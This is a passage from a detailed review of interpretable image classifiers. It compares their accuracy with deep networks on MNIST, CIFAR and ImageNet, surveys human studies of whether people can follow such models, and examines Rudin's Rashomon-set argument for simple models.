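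Removing the feed-forward blocks may not require deriving the network from a compression objective. Bai and colleagues also replaced every feed-forward block in ordinary vision transformers with the operation that sets negative values to zero, which removed about 66% of the parameters. A small version scored 93.67% on CIFAR-10, against 93.58% for the original, although the reduced network started from pretrained weights and was trained partly with a teacher network.

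### What "white-box" covers

In their longer paper, Yu and colleagues call a network white-box if the motivation and structure of each layer are well understood. This definition covers only one of the four kinds of transparency, namely that every layer has a known purpose.

On the other three tests, CRATE is hardly easier to understand than an ordinary transformer. CRATE-Base has 22.8 million parameters. Attention mixes the patches in every layer, so the final score can't be split exactly into evidence from each patch. A reader knows that the columns of U₃ in the seventh layer should span a subspace that many tokens lie close to, but not whether that subspace has to do with fur, wheels or sky. The theory assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular to one another, and Yu and colleagues found that the learned ones roughly were, increasingly so in later layers, but this doesn't show what any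 subspace represents.

The strongest evidence that the design makes a network's features easier to interpret comes from segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Yang and colleagues used a program called MaskCut to extract object outlines from the features of networks trained only to classify, then compared them with hand-drawn outlines in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Average precision, out of a perfect 100, was 0.4 for an ordinary ViT, 1.0 for CRATE, 1.1 for CRATE-α-Base and 1.4 for CRATE-α-Large.

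The derived networks are clearly better than the ViT, and in the published examples their outlines often follow the main object. But a score of 1.4 out of 100 is very low. Ordinary vision transformers trained without labels can also develop attention maps that outline objects, as the self-supervised method DINO showed. Like a BagNet's evidence map, an outline can show where the object is but not why the network classified it as a ship.

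A known objective also does not determine what a network uses to tell classes apart. In the two-group example, the rate reduction is 0.21 whether the two directions stand for two kinds of bird or for the backgrounds behind them. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied the form of rate reduction in which the groups are the classes. They prove that a network relying entirely on the background can reach the best possible value of the objective, and then get every answer wrong when the backgrounds are swapped.

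They also trained a ResNet-18 with this objective on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. On test pictures with the opposite backgrounds, accuracy was 46.84%, and only 10.90% for waterbirds over land. The experiment did not involve CRATE, and ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will ignore backgrounds either. But even though the objective was fully known, the network's dependence on backgrounds became clear only when it was tested on pictures with swapped backgrounds.

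## Why does the gap widen from MNIST to ImageNet?

Few researchers have tested the same kind of transparent classifier on all four main benchmarks. The table gives one result per benchmark for each kind, from a classifier that uses no hand-built features where such a result exists.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of pixels | 92.6% | 39.5% | – | – | none |
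| Single oblique tree | 94.74% | – | – | – | none |
| Deep forest | 99.26% | 69.00% | – | – | sliding windows |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | 99.33% | 75.4% | 50.3% | – | three machines combined on CIFAR-100 |
| Convolutional logic gates | 99.35% | 71.01% | 30.96% | – | thresholded pixels |
| Fixed wavelets | 99.2% | 72.3% | 56.8% | 27.0% | designed filters; weighted sum on top, but a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-100 |
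| Fisher vectors | – | – | – | 54.3% | hand-built features; 2010 test images |
| Lookup tables | – | 95.59% | 78.87% | 53.69% | distilled from a ResNet; ImageNet at 64×64 |
| BagNet-17 | – | 85.4% | – | 56.5% | deep network scores each patch; CIFAR-10 images enlarged |
| Neural-backed tree | – | 97.55% | 82.97% | 76.60% | deep network computes the features |
| CRATE-α | – | 99.10% | 92.57% | 84.6% | pretrained on ImageNet-21K; ImageNet at 336×336 |
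| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.05% | 94.97% | 75.92% | 69.8% | LeNet-5 on MNIST, ResNet-18 on the rest |

Transparent models that learn from pixels or fixed features are mostly close to LeNet-5 in accuracy on MNIST but far behind ResNet-18 on photographs. The transparent models that stay accurate on photographs contain a deep network or copy one.

How much the models fall behind depends on the measure:

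| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | MNIST | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Weighted sum | CIFAR-10 | 55.5 | 12.0 |
| Fixed wavelets | MNIST | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fixed wavelets | CIFAR-10 | 22.7 | 5.5 |
| Fixed wavelets | ImageNet | 42.8 | 2.4 |

The weighted sum is already a poor classifier on MNIST, where it makes almost eight times as many errors as LeNet-5. The ratios are larger against a stronger baseline, a convolutional network trained with distorted copies of the digits. LeCun lists its error as 0.38%, which is about a twentieth of the weighted sum's and half of the wavelets'.

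The wavelets' error rate is about the same as a ResNet's on MNIST but 5.5 times as high on CIFAR-10, so photographs are harder for the wavelets than for the ResNet. On ImageNet the ratio is smaller because ResNet-18 also gets 30% of the images wrong.

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as MNIST, members of a class look less alike, the backgrounds are cluttered, and each image has almost 200 times as many pixel values. Many transparent models also have no information about which pixels are neighbours.

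### More classes

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain why the weighted sum does so much worse on CIFAR-10. It could still explain why ImageNet is difficult. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding classes on logic-gate networks. These networks seemed likely to do worse with more classes because they divide their last layer among them. A last layer of 64,000 gates gives each class 6,400 gates when there are ten classes, but only 32 when there are 2,000.

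The first test used artificial images of 784 bits. Each class had between 5 and 40 fixed bits, and the rest were random. Every image of a class therefore contained the same pattern in the same place, and the only difficulty was telling many patterns apart.

An ordinary fully connected network with three layers of 512 units stayed above 86% accuracy up to 100 classes, but fell to around 50% with 1,000 to 2,000 classes. A logic-gate network with 256,000 gates per layer was the most accurate model up to 300 classes and remained more accurate than the ordinary network at 2,000. Some of the decline is unavoidable because a five-bit pattern appears by chance in one of every 32 random images.

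The result depended heavily on the temperature, a number that divides each class's count of 1s before softmax turns the counts into probabilities. With 2,000 classes, 32 gates per class and a temperature of 100, the correct class gets a probability of only e^0.32 / (e^0.32 + 1,999), or 0.07%, even if all its gates output 1 and all the others output 0. Training then hardly distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. Ten classes and a temperature of 1 cause the opposite problem, since a lead of five gates out of 6,400 already gives one class almost all the probability.

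Brändle's team then combined images of handwritten digits and letters, Japanese characters and clothing into one dataset of up to 67 classes. For each logic-gate network, the table gives the accuracy at the best of five temperatures, which slightly favours these networks over the ordinary network.

| Classes | Ordinary network | Flat logic gates | Convolutional logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.58% | 99.27% | 97.00% |
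| 11 | 96.20% | 97.40% | 98.04% |
| 27 | 92.37% | 93.30% | 96.89% |
| 67 | 83.53% | 83.42% | 88.29% |

From 11 classes onwards, all three become less accurate as classes are added, but the logic gates don't fall behind.

On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32, the gap between a flat logic-gate network and an ordinary one widened as classes were added. Both received the same thresholded pixels, with three cutoffs per colour value. The logic-gate network came close to the ordinary one up to about 100 classes, but beyond that it fell behind at every temperature tested. Doubling its gates per layer to 512,000 made no significant difference. The same kind of network had handled 2,000 artificial classes, so the number of classes alone can't explain the gap.

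Brändle and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is that real photographs of one class vary far more than the artificial images do. The second is that a gate in the sixth layer can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, which is 8% of an artificial image but only 0.7% of the 9,216 bits of a thresholded photograph. Hundreds of gates contribute to each class's score, so together they can cover the whole picture, but each gate can combine only a small part of it. The team did not test these explanations separately.

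More classes widen the gap in percentage points. BagNet-17 trailed ResNet-50 by 3.7 points on ten ImageNet classes in the *PatchGuard* experiments, and it trails by 19.6 points on all 1,000. Relative to ResNet-50's error rate, however, BagNet-17's falls from about 10 times as high to 1.8 times. The ten classes were also easy to tell apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their similarity.

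### Variation and clutter

A set of toy photographs called NORB allows a more controlled test. For *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) photographed 50 toys from five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. They painted all the toys the same green and used grey images, so only shape could distinguish the categories. Two cameras side by side recorded each toy from nine heights and many angles, under six kinds of lighting. The classifiers trained on five toys from each category and were tested on the other five.

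In the plainest version of the dataset, every toy is centred, scaled to a standard size and placed on a uniform background. A classifier using a weighted sum of pixels misclassified 30.2% of these images, compared with 12.0% on MNIST in LeCun's earlier tests, even though MNIST has twice as many classes. A convolutional network misclassified 6.6% of the toy images. Because the images have no clutter, the weighted sum's errors probably come mostly from changes in viewpoint, lighting and shape, though the small number of training toys may also have contributed.

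LeCun argues that a classifier that compares whole images with templates needs exponentially more templates as the number of ways an object can vary increases. Nine heights, 18 angles and six kinds of lighting give 972 views of a single toy. If the toy can also move by up to three pixels in each direction, its 49 possible positions raise the total to 47,628 views.

The hardest version of NORB moves, rescales and slightly rotates the toys, and changes their brightness and contrast. It also puts them on textured backgrounds with a second toy near the edge, and adds a sixth category for pictures with no toy in the centre. In 2004 there were too many of these images to train a Gaussian-kernel classifier, which compares each new image with stored training images. LeCun later reported results for both methods:

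| NORB version | Gaussian kernel, error | Convolutional network, error | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.6% | 5.8% | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Moved and cluttered | 43.3% | 7.8% | 35.5 | 5.6 |

The gap is six times as large with the same toys and almost the same number of classes. This is the best evidence that image content can widen the gap without a large increase in classes.

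It is less clear how much of the increase is due to clutter and how much to movement. On plain backgrounds, movement raised a convolutional network's error only from 6.8% to 7.1%, and the weighted sum's only from 30.2% to 30.6%. Both training sets included moved toys. The kernel classifier has no matching result, but when it was trained on centred toys at 48×48 pixels, its error was 13.9% on centred test toys and 34% on moved ones. Movement may therefore account for part of its 43.3% error.

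Clutter is also hard for convolutional networks. With one camera instead of two, the network's error on the cluttered version rose from 7.8% to 20.8%. LeCun and colleagues saw a similar rise in 2004. They think the second camera helps because the difference between the two views reveals depth, and therefore the toy's outline. CIFAR and ImageNet photographs come from a single camera, so a classifier has to find the object without a second view.

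Zarka and colleagues attribute the wavelets' poor results on ImageNet to clutter and differences in structure within a class, since fixed wavelets compensate only for small shifts and distortions. Accuracy later jumped to about 70% when Guth, Zarka and Mallat added learned mixing between the wavelet layers. This fits the explanation but doesn't show whether learning mainly removes clutter or variation within a class.

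### Resolution

More pixels give a classifier more detail, but they also give many models more weights to learn. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant Recognition*, measured the effect on the plain NORB images:

| Image size | Gaussian kernel, error | Convolutional network, error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 11.8% | 11.3% | 1.0 |
| 48×48 | 12.5% | 8.7% | 1.4 |
| 96×96 | 14.1% | 6.6% | 2.1 |

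The kernel classifier and the convolutional network were almost equally accurate on the smallest images, but only the convolutional network improved on larger ones. LeCun later reduced the kernel classifier's error on 96×96 images to 11.6%, so the extra pixels did not necessarily harm its accuracy, but they hardly helped. Tests on shrunken ImageNet pictures may therefore understate how far a transparent model would trail on full-size ones.

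### Networks that ignore the layout

A weighted sum, a one-pixel tree and a randomly wired logic-gate network all treat an image as a list of numbers in no particular order. Fully connected networks do the same but are black boxes, so they can help separate the accuracy lost by ignoring the layout of the pixels from the accuracy lost by being transparent.

To reach roughly 70% on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues adjusted the contrast of each image, used principal components to reduce it to 782 uncorrelated numbers, and trained most layers without labels before the final training. They also inserted narrow layers that compute only weighted sums, which helped the training signal pass through the network. Without the unlabelled training, a smaller network of this kind scored 56.84%. Adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images raised the best score from 69.62% to 78.62%.

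A convolutional network from the same period, described in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), makes a suitable baseline:

| Training images | Fully connected | Convolutional | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as supplied | 69.62% | 90.92% | 21.3 | 3.3 |
| with altered copies | 78.62% | 92.75% | 14.1 | 2.9 |

The altered copies probably narrow the gap because they teach the fully connected network that a shifted ship is still a ship, an assumption built into convolution.

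The best flat logic-gate network scored 62.14% on CIFAR-10, almost 29 points below the convolutional network but only 7.5 below the fully connected one. Most of the 29-point gap therefore comes from ignoring the layout of the pixels, which also lowers a black box's accuracy, rather than from using logic gates. This split is approximate because the fully connected network had better-prepared inputs.

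Lin's team points out that any trained convolutional network can be rewritten as a fully connected one with the same accuracy by copying each filter's weights to every position and setting all other weights to zero. Good weights for a fully connected network therefore exist, but they are hard to find from a limited number of examples.

### Why convolution needs fewer examples

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that this difficulty can be severe. In one of its cases, each image is a ring of black pixels except for two white ones, which are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. The task is to tell which.

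Suppose the ring has 1,000 pixels and there are 100 training images with two white pixels each, so at most 200 pixels are ever white in training. Suppose also that pixels 500 and 501 are white in a test image, and that 501 and 502 were black in every training image. Swapping the positions of 501 and 502 leaves the training set unchanged, so a method that ignores the layout must treat the pair 500 and 501 in the same way as the pair 500 and 502. The white pixels touch only in the first pair, so on average the method can do no better than guess.

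At least 60% of test images have this problem, because each of the two swapped pixels had at most a 20% chance of being white in training. The method therefore gets at least 30% of the test images wrong on average, compared with 50% for pure guessing. In general, Li and his co-authors prove that such a method needs at least one example for every ten pixels to reach 75% accuracy.

A small convolutional network needs only one example of each kind, because its filter gives the same response to two touching white pixels anywhere on the ring. Nine random examples include both kinds more than 99% of the time, however many pixels the ring has.

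The proof applies to any learning method whose accuracy stays the same when the pixels of all the images are scrambled in the same way. These methods include weighted sums, one-pixel trees, random forests and Gaussian kernels, so the theorem applies to transparent models as well as fully connected networks.

The disadvantage can be larger still for fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from random weights. Li and colleagues studied the task of deciding which half of the inputs has the larger sum of squares. On this task, the number of examples such a network needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number. Convolutional networks were also consistently more accurate on a version that compared the red and green values in CIFAR-10 photographs.

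These tasks are much simpler than recognising a frog, so we can't use the theory to predict how many points of accuracy convolution adds on real benchmarks. In the ETH Zürich experiments, convolutional logic gates beat flat ones by 65.23% to 54.72% on CIFAR-10 and by 30.96% to 22.89% on CIFAR-100. Using the layout helps transparent models, but most of the gap remains, with ResNet-18 still about 30 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 45 on CIFAR-100.

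### Untested causes

No experiment seems to have changed one of these factors at a time on ImageNet while comparing transparent models with a convolutional network. Researchers could run one at 32×32 pixels, where even a weighted sum is practical. They could train each model on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, choosing similar classes in some runs and very different ones in others, and repeat the runs on larger images. Pasting the objects onto plain backgrounds, as in NORB, would separate the effect of clutter from that of variation within a class.

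Differences in research effort may also explain part of the gap. Researchers have been refining convolutional networks for decades, while the method for training logic gates by gradient descent dates from 2022. Brändle's team raised a convolutional logic-gate network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.80% to 65.23% by changing only one setting, the temperature. Careful tuning may therefore raise the newer models' accuracy well above their published scores.

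## Can a person follow these classifiers by hand?

A less accurate classifier may still be worth having if people can understand it, but "understand" has several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability, defined earlier, applies to the whole model, which a person must be able to work through in reasonable time.
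- Decomposability applies to the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a tree node picks out patients with high blood pressure.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training method. Mathematicians can prove, for instance, that training converges to a unique solution.

Simulatability, or whether a person can work through a model's calculations in reasonable time, can depend on the size of the model or on the work needed for one prediction. The two differ for a tree, which may have thousands of nodes even though each image passes through only a few. Lipton says that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks human limits restrict it to a range of a few orders of magnitude. He therefore does not consider linear models, rule lists or trees inherently interpretable, since a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

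Later authors often use the third term more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both apply it to the procedure that leads from input to output. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar stored example meets this looser definition, no matter how many examples it stores.

### A linear digit classifier

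Softmax regression on MNIST has 7,840 weights, which would fill about 20 pages at 400 to a page. One decision takes eleven hours by hand, so few people would call the model simulatable. It does have algorithmic transparency, because with a small penalty on squared weights there is exactly one best set of weights, and training approaches it from any starting point.

Decomposability is less clear, because each weight has a definite role but applies to a pixel that has no meaning of its own. Lipton counts raw inputs as meaningful, though he is contrasting them with heavily engineered features. His view is reasonable for a whole image but hard to defend for a single pixel out of 784.

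The overview *Interpretability in ML* shows some of the weights of such a classifier first as numbers, from which a reader learns almost nothing, and then as templates, in which the shapes of a 0 and a 3 are visible. The reader can then view the same model as ten images, each with a recognisable shape. A person could lay a template over a digit and estimate the match in seconds, but the estimate would be useless when two classes have similar scores.

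### How long would one image take?

The table allows five seconds for each multiplication, comparison or gate. The times are rough and leave out the final additions.

| Classifier | Benchmark | Accuracy | Steps for one image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel tree, 3 levels | MNIST | 50% | 3 comparisons | 15 seconds |
| One-pixel tree, 19 levels | MNIST | 88.05% | up to 19 comparisons | 1½ minutes |
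| Sparse oblique tree, 37 nodes | MNIST | 94.31% | perhaps 480 multiplications | 40 minutes |
| Weighted sum | MNIST | about 92% | 7,840 multiplications | 11 hours |
| Flat logic gates, learned wiring | MNIST | 98.45% | 8,000 gates | 11 hours |
| Flat Tsetlin machine | MNIST | 97.90% | at least 20,000 literals | at least 28 hours |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | MNIST | 99.11% | about 7 million literals | over a year |
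| Convolutional logic gates, medium | CIFAR-10 | 71.01% | 3.08 million gates | 6 months |
| BagNet-17, last layer only | ImageNet | 56.5% | 2 million multiplications | 4 months |

The Tsetlin machines come from Thambawita and colleagues and have 2,000 clauses for each digit. The estimate for the flat machine counts only one literal check per clause, which is enough to reject the clause if that literal is false. The convolutional machine may need a check at each of 361 positions, although position literals would quickly rule out some of them.

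A person can work through only the trees in one sitting. The sparse oblique tree is the best compromise, since it is more accurate than the weighted sum and takes a small fraction of the time. The small logic-gate network takes no longer than the weighted sum and makes about a fifth as many errors. But it still takes eleven hours, and the person would understand hardly any of the 8,000 bits they had worked out.

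A person could not feasibly follow a BagNet by hand. Its last layer alone would take four months, and the billions of multiplications in its backbone would take centuries. Given a printed map of the evidence for one class, a person could average the values, but would have to trust that each value was correct.

### Do clear models help people?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people, which used apartment prices instead of images. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. These participants guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, then gave their own estimate. The four versions of the model gave the same prediction for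 nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

Seeing a model's weights helped people guess its prediction when it used two features, but with eight features, people who saw the weights guessed worse than people who did not. People did not follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although they would have done better by copying either one.

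The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

The other two experiments suggest the problem was information overload. People with clear models corrected mistakes better if they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments removed nearly all the disadvantage. If eight weights overload people, 784 printed numbers will too, though a template may be easier to take in than a table.

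### Experiments on image classifiers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. The studies tested BagNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPNet, which adds up an image's similarities to stored patches. They also included GradCAM for comparison, which computes heat maps for an ordinary network after the network has classified an image.

In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanations for four possible classes, with the class names hidden, and picked the correct class. In another task, they picked the class the model had chosen. Guessing would score 25% in both.

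| Explanation | Found the correct class (model right) | Found the model's choice (model right) | Found the model's choice (model wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 45.6% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | – | – |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | – | – |
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% |

To find a BagNet's choice, participants only had to pick the map with the most evidence. They managed this about half the time at best, apparently because the maps for the leading classes looked alike. They found the black box easier to predict than the BagNet, even though the black box's heat maps were approximate and the BagNet's were exact.

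ProtoTree's full tree had 511 nodes and required up to ten decisions per image, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants understood how trees work, correctly answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's, so the difficulty was what Lipton calls decomposability rather than the number of steps.

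Explanations also made people too trusting. When participants saw a single wrong prediction with its explanation, they accepted it 57.6% of the time for BagNet and 62.8% for ProtoTree. They would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the HIVE questionnaires asked for finely graded ratings of vague ideas and hid the similarity values that prototype models use. These objections weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not the BagNet result.

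In surveys on neural-backed decision trees, Wan and colleagues showed people three CIFAR-10 images and asked which one the model had misclassified. People who saw the tree's path, without its final decision, were right in 237 of 600 responses. People who saw heat maps and class probabilities were right in 87 of 600. Random guessing would be right about 200 times, so the paths helped only slightly, and the heat maps or probabilities seem to have misled people. The paper describes the result with paths as nearly three times better than the other, without comparing either to chance. Hiding the final decision made the task harder, since about 37% of the tree's errors occur at that step.

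In a second survey, people classified badly blurred images with help from both models. They agreed with the tree in 52% of responses, although it was right on only 30% of the images. In a third survey, people chose which explanation they trusted more. Among those who chose between the tree and the heat map, 65.9% preferred the tree, rising to 73.5% for images that both models had misclassified. Wan and colleagues present these results as a gain in trust, but this trust doesn't help people catch errors, because it was higher when the model was wrong.

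More recently, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 377 people about features inside six ordinary vision transformers. The study used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network, to split a layer's activity into many separate features. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labels scored 86, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels, scored 71. But when other participants described the features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's.

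The same paper casts doubt on an older test, in which people choose which of two images activates a feature. On ResNet-50, participants scored 60.0% instead of the expected 50% even after the researchers replaced the most informative examples with nearly uninformative ones. People can do well on that test by elimination, without understanding the feature.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 465 people could learn to predict a network's output on new images. VisionLogic's explanations helped significantly more than two established methods in two of three tasks, one of which was to tell how a network separated huskies from wolves. ACE, one of the established methods, left people close to the baseline in both of those tasks.

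Studying features one by one is slow. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 people and was limited to two neurons because those two took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need more than ten working weeks to study the 2,048 features of a BagNet.

All of these image models contain a deep network. There seems to be no published experiment on whether people can predict the output of a Tsetlin machine, a logic-gate network or a tree trained on pixels.

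### Pixels have no meaning of their own

The main objection to transparency in pixel-based classifiers is that readers can't compare a rule about pixel 400 with anything they already know, as they could a rule about blood pressure. On this view, transparency is of little use even if the model is small.

The three-level tree on MNIST pixels in *Interpretability in ML* is 50% accurate, but nobody can tell from looking at it why training chose those pixels. Another tree in the paper, of the same depth, uses five measurements with obvious meanings, including the digit's width, height and number of corners. Its rules make sense, such as labelling a digit as a 1 if it is less than 7.5 pixels wide. But it was only 33% accurate on the training images, or about 50% with ten levels. Better measurements would probably narrow the difference in accuracy.

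A classifier's size can also make it hard to follow by hand. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) counts any function too complicated for a human to comprehend as a black box. By that definition, the team of 22 Tsetlin machines with 1.4 million clauses is a black box, even though anyone can read each clause.

However, this objection depends on readers having to interpret one pixel at a time. They can also interpret larger units, such as templates, pictures of clauses and the weights of an oblique tree node. On centred digits, these often look like strokes. On photographs, they rarely look like anything, because objects vary in position and appearance. The objection is therefore much stronger for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than for MNIST.

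### Uses that do not require simulation

Transparency still has benefits even if nobody can carry out the computation. For example, exact attribution shows a person where to look. Djoumessi and colleagues had six eye doctors grade three sets of 60 retinal photographs, one without help, one with the BagNet's answer and confidence, and one with both of these and up to 12 boxes around the strongest evidence. The researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them. Without calculating anything, the doctors could look inside a box and judge for themselves whether it contained a damaged blood vessel.

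Three differences may explain why the boxes helped these doctors while similar maps did little for the participants in HIVE: the doctors were experts, the L1 penalty left few regions to inspect, and the doctors had to judge the eye rather than guess the model's answer.

In formal verification, a computer does the calculation. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image 4 points higher for 3 than for 8, and the absolute differences between the two templates add up to 150. If no pixel changes by more than 0.02, the lead can shrink by at most 0.02 × 150 = 3, so 3 still scores higher than 8. With the same limit, a one-pixel tree's answer can change only if a pixel tested on the image's path is within 0.02 of its threshold, which a person could check by hand in a few minutes. Checking a large logic circuit requires a SAT solver.

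The same lack of meaningful units limits these proofs. A solver can prove statements about pixel values, but nobody knows how to write "this picture contains a ship" as such a statement, so the solver can't prove that a classifier recognises every ship.

A third use is finding shortcuts. People found the border weights in the bilinear digit models, and the car-free patches that a BagNet counted as evidence for "car", without simulating a model. A program ranked the evidence, and people noticed what should not have been there. The note about unusual apartments similarly directed attention to the few cases that needed it.

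Researchers can also find shortcuts in black boxes. Geng and colleagues take the features that contribute most to an ordinary network's decision and blur parts of the image until each feature switches off. Sometimes no blurred region switches a feature off, so its source in the image remains unknown, whereas the location of a BagNet's evidence is always known.

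## Is vision an exception to the claim that interpretability costs no accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks an interpretable model can usually match the accuracy of a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables in which every column means something. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes more than 130 inputs, but three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. When Rudin helped to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models let her team correct errors in the data, which improved the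 predictions significantly.

Reading an image classifier could also help people find and fix problems in its data, which could make it more accurate. Rudin cites a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-rays, which identifies the type of machine and not the disease. Scores on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet can't test this part of her argument, because nobody revises the data after reading the model.

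Her claims about accuracy on images are more cautious. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, lists images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm matters, and writes that sparsity "in pixel space does not make sense". She claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into a vision network without losing accuracy.

In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) see no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even on the hardest vision benchmarks. But their definition of "interpretable" changes with the data. They prefer a sparse model for tables, so that a person can understand its full calculation, but for photographs they accept a neural network that makes some intermediate steps visible. They concede that a person may not understand how this network gets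 from the image to its features. Their claim about vision therefore doesn't cover fully transparent classifiers.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well starts from the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is close to the best. If the best model has a training error of 5% and the allowance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of at most 6%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The argument runs as follows:

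1. On many datasets, a large number of different models fit about equally well.
2. A large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one.
3. A simple, accurate model therefore probably exists, even if nobody has found it yet.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) express this mathematically in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. In one of their examples, 1% of 100,000 possible models are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. If 526 models are simple, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them is good.

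In practice, simple models aren't selected at random, so a more general theorem replaces that assumption with two others. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must change its error only slightly. If both assumptions hold and the Rashomon set is large enough, it contains simple models.

### Does the argument work for pixels?

Many different networks classify photographs about equally well. In the *ViT-5* comparison, a vision transformer, which uses attention, and a convolutional network, which uses sliding filters, were half a point apart on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes it as typical that models can be equally accurate while processing the data in substantially different ways.

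But Rudin's argument needs good models that make different predictions, and there is less room for that when the best model is nearly perfect. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove a limit for problems with two classes. If the best model has error L and the allowance is θ, the average disagreement between the good models' sets of predictions is at most

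2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ

With an allowance of one point, the limit is about 45% when the best model gets 30% of the examples wrong and about 4% when it gets 0.2% wrong.

Errors of 30% are normal when the outcome is partly random. Whether someone will be arrested in the next two years depends on events that haven't happened yet, whereas a clear photograph of a frog contains enough information to identify it. When Semenova and Chen's team added random label errors to tables of data, the number of good decision trees grew on average. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also links noisy processes to large Rashomon sets, and large sets to simple, accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) claims only that very sparse models perform like black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. ImageNet also has many disputed labels,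 but simple models are still less accurate than black boxes on it.

The second step, from many good models to a simple one, is weaker still on pixels. It requires simple models that can closely approximate complex ones. A decision tree divides the space of inputs into pieces and gives one answer in each. In one of the approximation results that Semenova, Rudin and Parr rely on, the error bound for such a model with N pieces and d inputs shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is 4 times as many with two inputs, about 1,000 times with ten, and about 10^236 times with MNIST's 784 pixels.

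The theorem is a worst-case guarantee. Real digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a small tree could still classify them accurately, though the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

As a practical test, Semenova, Rudin and Parr also suggest running several standard algorithms and seeing whether they perform alike. They tried five, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 datasets. Wherever they measured a large Rashomon set, the five algorithms were within about 5 points of one another. One of the 38 datasets, MNIST reduced to 0s and 1s, was so easy that shallow trees fitted it well.

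On CIFAR-10, by contrast, softmax regression scored 37%, a random forest 50% and a ResNet 94% in Zhou and Feng's comparison. The test therefore gives no sign of a large Rashomon set, though it doesn't prove that the set is small. Semenova and colleagues measured the set's size by sampling trees of depth seven, and they warn that this method may not suit images. Still, Rudin makes the argument only for cases where no algorithm dominates the others, and deep networks clearly dominate on photographs.

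### Prototype networks

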